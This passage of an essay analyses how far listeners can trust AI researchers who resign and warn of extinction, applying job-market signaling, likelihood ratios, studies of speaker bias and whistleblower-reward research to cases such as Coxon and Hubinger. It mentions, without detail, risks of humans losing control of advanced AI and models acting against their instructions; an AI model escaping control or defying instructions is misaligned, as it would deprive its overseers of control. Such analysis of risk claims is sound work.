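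Her beliefs about AI also change what the money is worth to her. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone before she can spend any of a $4 million grant. The grant is then worth $3.2 million to her on average. A colleague who dismisses the danger values an identical grant at the full $4 million, so he would lose more by resigning.

The possible benefit of the warning can far exceed all these sums if she counts other people's lives. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average. Someone who believes her post could do that might value it more than any stock grant. But she couldn't reliably check that estimate, and if she put the reduction at one in a trillion instead, the expected benefit would fall to less than a hundredth of a life.

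## How much should a speaker's interest change what a listener believes?

A researcher who expects a catastrophe can value the same stock very differently from one who doesn't. That difference affects what a listener can learn from a resignation more than the size of the stock grant does.

### When a sacrifice separates believers from pretenders

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be and must judge by things the applicant can change, such as education. A degree distinguishes more productive workers from less productive ones only if getting it is less of a burden for the more productive, perhaps because they find studying easier. If the burden were the same for everyone, all applicants would respond to the offered wages in the same way, and employers could learn nothing about their productivity from a degree.

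In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and pays y for y units of education. A more productive group is worth 2 and pays only y/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and a wage of 1 to everybody else. The less productive workers won't bother to study if

1 > 2 − y*

and the more productive ones will study if

2 − y*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. If the employer asks for less than 1 unit, everyone studies, and if it asks for more than 2, nobody does.

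A resignation can distinguish sincere researchers from insincere ones in the same way, provided that the sincere ones lose less by leaving. Fear of extinction can reduce their loss. In the earlier example, a researcher who saw a 20% risk of extinction from AI valued a $4 million grant at $3.2 million, while her sceptical colleague valued it at the full $4 million. If each of them valued the attention from a dramatic exit at $3.5 million, she would leave and he would stay.

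Coxon's resignation is just as informative even if giving up his stock mattered little to him. A critic could say that it did, because money means less to a man who thinks the world may end by 2030. That may be true, but only if he really holds the belief, so anyone who raises this objection has already accepted that he is sincere.

Fear of extinction does not always make leaving cheaper, though. If the researcher expected to earn her reward over the same four years, such as through a salary from a safety organisation, she would have to mark it down by 20% too, and neither she nor her colleague would leave for less than $4 million. Fear also barely reduces the value of money due soon. Someone who spread a 20% risk evenly over four years would take about 3% off $500,000 that she could spend in eight months. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out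 of control already", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, but the first instalment of his hypothetical grant was only two months away.

A believer may also expect AI stock to rise sharply before anything goes wrong. If she thinks the shares will triple but sees a 20% risk, she values her $4 million grant at 4 × 3 × 0.8 = $9.6 million. Her sceptical colleague, who expects the price to stay flat, values his at $4 million. She would give up more than twice as much as he would by leaving now, so a $5 million reward for leaving would tempt him but not her. At a 20% risk, she loses more than he does if she expects the shares to be worth over 1.25 times what he expects.

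Some people who leave do have a low opinion of the company's stock, as Andrew Ho did, though he did not warn of catastrophe. A less honest person who shared his view of the stock could resign at little financial cost and pretend to fear human extinction.

Conscience may still separate the two, because a researcher who thinks she is helping to build something lethal suffers by staying in a way that a colleague who finds the fear silly does not. Spence counted such psychic costs as well as money. In the example with the soaring stock, she would leave for the $5 million reward only if a clear conscience were worth another $4.6 million to her. Her resignation would then be very good evidence of sincerity, but outsiders rarely know what a departing researcher expected the shares to do.

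Employers can also check their judgments more easily than people who read resignation letters can. After hiring someone, they find out how productive that person is and adjust what they pay people with that degree. Readers almost never find out what a researcher privately believed, so if they are wrong about which resignations are sincere, they may stay wrong.

### Putting a number on sincerity

A listener can measure the strength of this kind of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a sincere person would do something divided by the probability that an insincere person would. It updates the odds that the speaker is sincere:

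new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Nobody has measured the ratio for AI resignations, so this example uses hypothetical numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers who fear a catastrophe and 1,000 who don't but would be willing to say they do. If 8% of the sincere group and 2% of the insincere group resign and warn, the public hears 80 sincere warnings and 20 insincere ones. The ratio is 4, so a listener who started from even odds should be 80% confident that any one of these warnings is sincere.

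If fame, book contracts and grants raise the share who resign and warn to 12% of the sincere group and 8% of the insincere group, the public hears 120 sincere warnings and 80 insincere ones. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the listener's confidence to 60%. The rewards produce more sincere warnings but make each warning less convincing.

The effect also depends on how confident the listener was to begin with.

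| Confidence before the resignation | After it, with a ratio of 4 | After it, with a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 27% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |

A listener might already be 90% confident because the researcher had expressed the same fears for years without an audience. For that listener, the rewards make a difference of only four percentage points. Coxon raised his concerns with his bosses before he resigned, which is a reason to start above 50% in his case.

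A reward lowers the ratio only if the researcher could foresee it. After Coxon's 150 million views, the next researcher to resign can more easily foresee a large audience, so the same act by them would be somewhat weaker evidence.

### Sincere people can be wrong

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment on two reasons to doubt a speaker, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small western town whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. The company could make major changes at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk permanently polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

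The researchers varied the lawyer's background and audience. He had worked with either industry or environmental groups, and he spoke either to the company's workers or to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism. They used the term "reporting bias" for a speaker's unwillingness to say what he really thinks. For example, a candidate may praise the river to environmentalists just to win their votes. The researchers used "knowledge bias" for a distorted picture of the facts, which a lawyer who has spent his career among environmentalists may have even if he means every word.

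Participants judged a candidate insincere when he told his audience what it wanted to hear, and they gave his position less weight. When his background suggested that his knowledge was biased, they thought he was sincere but still doubted he was right. He was more persuasive when his background led them to expect him to argue the opposite.

A researcher who gives up stock is like the speaker who addressed the company's workers. His sacrifice counters the suspicion that he says whatever pays, but not the suspicion that he has heard only one side. People don't always judge speakers as they should, but the participants in the experiment were right to distinguish these two suspicions.

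Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separated the two qualities in a similar way. They defined a source's expertise as the correlation people perceive between its reports and what later checks reveal, as with a doctor whose diagnoses often match post-mortem findings. They defined bias as whatever people think skews the reports in a particular direction. A lab researcher may have a good record of predicting how the next model will perform, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and forfeiting a grant can't make up for the lack of one.

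A speaker's sincerity can matter little to whether a warning is true. In another illustrative example, a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and that insiders are 1.5 times as likely to fear one if it is coming as if it isn't. A warning he knows to be sincere raises his estimate to 7.3%, while one he knows to be insincere leaves it at 5%. If he is 80% sure the speaker is sincere, his estimate rises to 6.9%, and if he is 60% sure, it rises to 6.4%, so the whole dispute about stock and book contracts changes his estimate by half a percentage point.

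If he thought insiders were much better judges, with a ratio of 10 instead of 1.5, he would reach about 29% or 23%. So his opinion of how well insiders can forecast matters far more than his opinion of one researcher's motives.

A speaker who takes an unexpected position may even distract people from the argument. In Wood's experiment, 288 students read an interview in which a man argued against their view on restricting pornography on campus. Readers thought him less biased when his position didn't fit his known views on free speech, and he was somewhat more persuasive, though the overall effect on opinions was only marginally significant. These readers also remembered fewer of his arguments than readers who knew nothing about his background. Wood suggested that they had relied on his apparent lack of bias instead of studying what he said.

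Readers impressed that a researcher gave up a grant might pay less attention to the arguments in that researcher's warning about AI. But an earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken, on topics that mattered more to students, found that people remembered more of a speaker's arguments when the speaker's position surprised them. Extinction presumably matters to readers too, so they may pay closer attention to the warning.

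### Were they worried before they joined?

Knowledge bias is a particular problem at a lab that attracts people who already fear AI. Suppose 1,000 researchers are looking for work, and 100 of them fear extinction from AI. If a lab known for its caution hires 50 of those 100 and 50 of the other 900, half its staff will fear extinction before they have learned anything at the lab. An outsider who hears that half the people closest to the technology are afraid could easily conclude that they have seen something alarming there.

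This explains part of Coxon's warning. Since he chose Anthropic for its reputation on safety, he presumably worried about the risks before he arrived. But he then changed his mind about the company's safety efforts. Asianet Newsable reported that he concluded even earnest safety work could not make it responsible to build human-level AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's hiring could explain why he was worried, but not why he stopped trusting the company. His change of mind is therefore better evidence than his fear, though four months is a short time to judge a company.

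A survey of the wider field avoids some of this problem. Nolan cites a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI. So the concern goes beyond people who chose to work at a cautious lab. But worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, and the survey predates ChatGPT.

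Selection can also make a lab's staff look too calm. The most frightened researchers may refuse to work at any lab, and some of those who do join will leave, as Coxon did.

### Do rewards attract false claims?

In the example with 2,000 researchers, rewards made each warning less convincing because they increased the share of warnings that came from pretenders. Research on fraud whistleblowers suggests that rewards don't always have this effect.

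Between 1994 and 2007, three appeals-court rulings made lawsuits under the False Claims Act more lucrative in some parts of the United States. One allowed whistleblowers to win more than the damages they had initially claimed. Dey and colleagues used 5,138 lawsuits to compare courts that had to follow these rulings with courts that did not.

Where the rewards rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5% longer, which the economists took as a sign that the information was more valuable. The share of cases the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share ending in a settlement rose by 3%. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with bad cases, those shares should have fallen.

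Even so, fewer than 30% of the lawsuits with available court documents ended in a settlement. In a 2019 draft, Dey and colleagues wrote that a similar figure raised the concern that cash rewards "trigger many meritless allegations". By 2021 they had found no support for the idea that larger rewards mainly add meritless cases. Both statements can be true, since many of the cases may have been weak even if larger rewards did not increase the share of weak ones.

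A reward also does not show that a whistleblower acted only for money. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that payments made people significantly more likely to report wrongdoing and did not substantially weaken their concern for what others would think. However, Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan argue that very large rewards can reduce whistleblowing, according to *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* (McCombs School of Business).

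The reassuring result doesn't apply directly to AI warnings, because the False Claims Act has filters that publishing and the news media lack. A whistleblower earns nothing unless the government recovers money, and successful whistleblowers in the 2021 study waited an average of four years after filing. Someone who invents a fraud can therefore expect to do a lot of work for nothing. The Act also bars claims that copy an earlier lawsuit or repeat what is already public, and the second of these rules would exclude Coxon's warning.

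Fraud also leaves records that investigators and economists can check. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), Leder-Luis matched several whistleblower lawsuits with large samples of the bills that healthcare providers had sent to Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people. He estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements had saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring fraud. He studied only successful lawsuits, so his results don't show how many whistleblowers were wrong.

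A publisher, by contrast, pays for a book about extinction by 2030 long before anyone knows whether the prediction is right. The findings on fraud apply best to warnings that contain checkable facts, such as a claim that a lab skipped a safety test, and are little help in judging long-range forecasts. A researcher could make his forecast more like a fraud claim by adding short-term predictions that could turn out wrong. Coxon's remark that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 is close to such a prediction, but he would have to define "out of control" before anyone could check it.

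### Staff who stay, executives who reassure and critics who invest

According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one, though he believed it was trying its best. In a follow-up reproduced by Financial Express (2026), he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than the company had expected.

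Hubinger made no sacrifice like Coxon's, but his awkward admission that Anthropic had no plan is hard to explain by self-interest. His claim that present models pose low risk is what a company selling those models would want customers to hear. The 10% figure also serves his interest, since his job is to reduce the danger and a frightening estimate makes his team look more important. A listener who judges his statement remark by remark, as courts do with confessions, would give extra weight to the admission but not to the 10% figure.

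Staying at a lab is very weak evidence that a researcher's fear of extinction is insincere, though some people will doubt that anyone with that fear would keep working there. In the example where 8% of sincere researchers and 2% of insincere ones resign and warn, 92% and 98% do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.94, which lowers a 50% probability of sincerity only to 48%. Many of those who stay may think they can do more good from inside.

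Hubinger's sincerity doesn't make his figure accurate. The Next Web pointed out that it was a personal estimate, not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero. His agreement with Coxon, like Samuel Marks's, adds less than an outsider's would, because people at the same company hear many of the same arguments.

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to reassure the public. Nolan reported in September that they denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability, saying that more powerful models usually seem to follow users' intentions better. Both companies were preparing to sell shares. Executives in that position would probably say this whether or not they believed it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a listener learns almost nothing about what they think. The claim may still be true, and researchers can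 test it by measuring how often each model goes against its instructions and how much harm results.

Executives sometimes warn as well. Shortly before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution". If such warnings help to sell AI, he deserves less credit for speaking against his interest. Coxon claimed that executives and researchers are more candid in private than in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. If he is right, their public statements understate their fears, but outsiders cannot easily check what they say in private.

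Critics of AI alarm, such as the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, can have financial interests too. Both would have reason to dismiss the danger even if they privately feared it. A reader who discounts Coxon's warning because Coxon hoped to work for a nonprofit should discount their reassurances at least as much, since they have much more money at stake.

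An investment in AI doesn't prove that an investor who calls AI safe is wrong, or even insincere. A person who thinks AI is safe is more likely to invest in it, so the belief may have come before the investment. Similarly, a safety researcher may take a job at a nonprofit because he is already afraid of AI.

A speaker's motives matter less when the evidence is public. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts looked at the incidents already on record and argued for tighter oversight instead of panic. Some of these experts might profit from tighter oversight, but other people can examine the same incidents and judge the argument for themselves.
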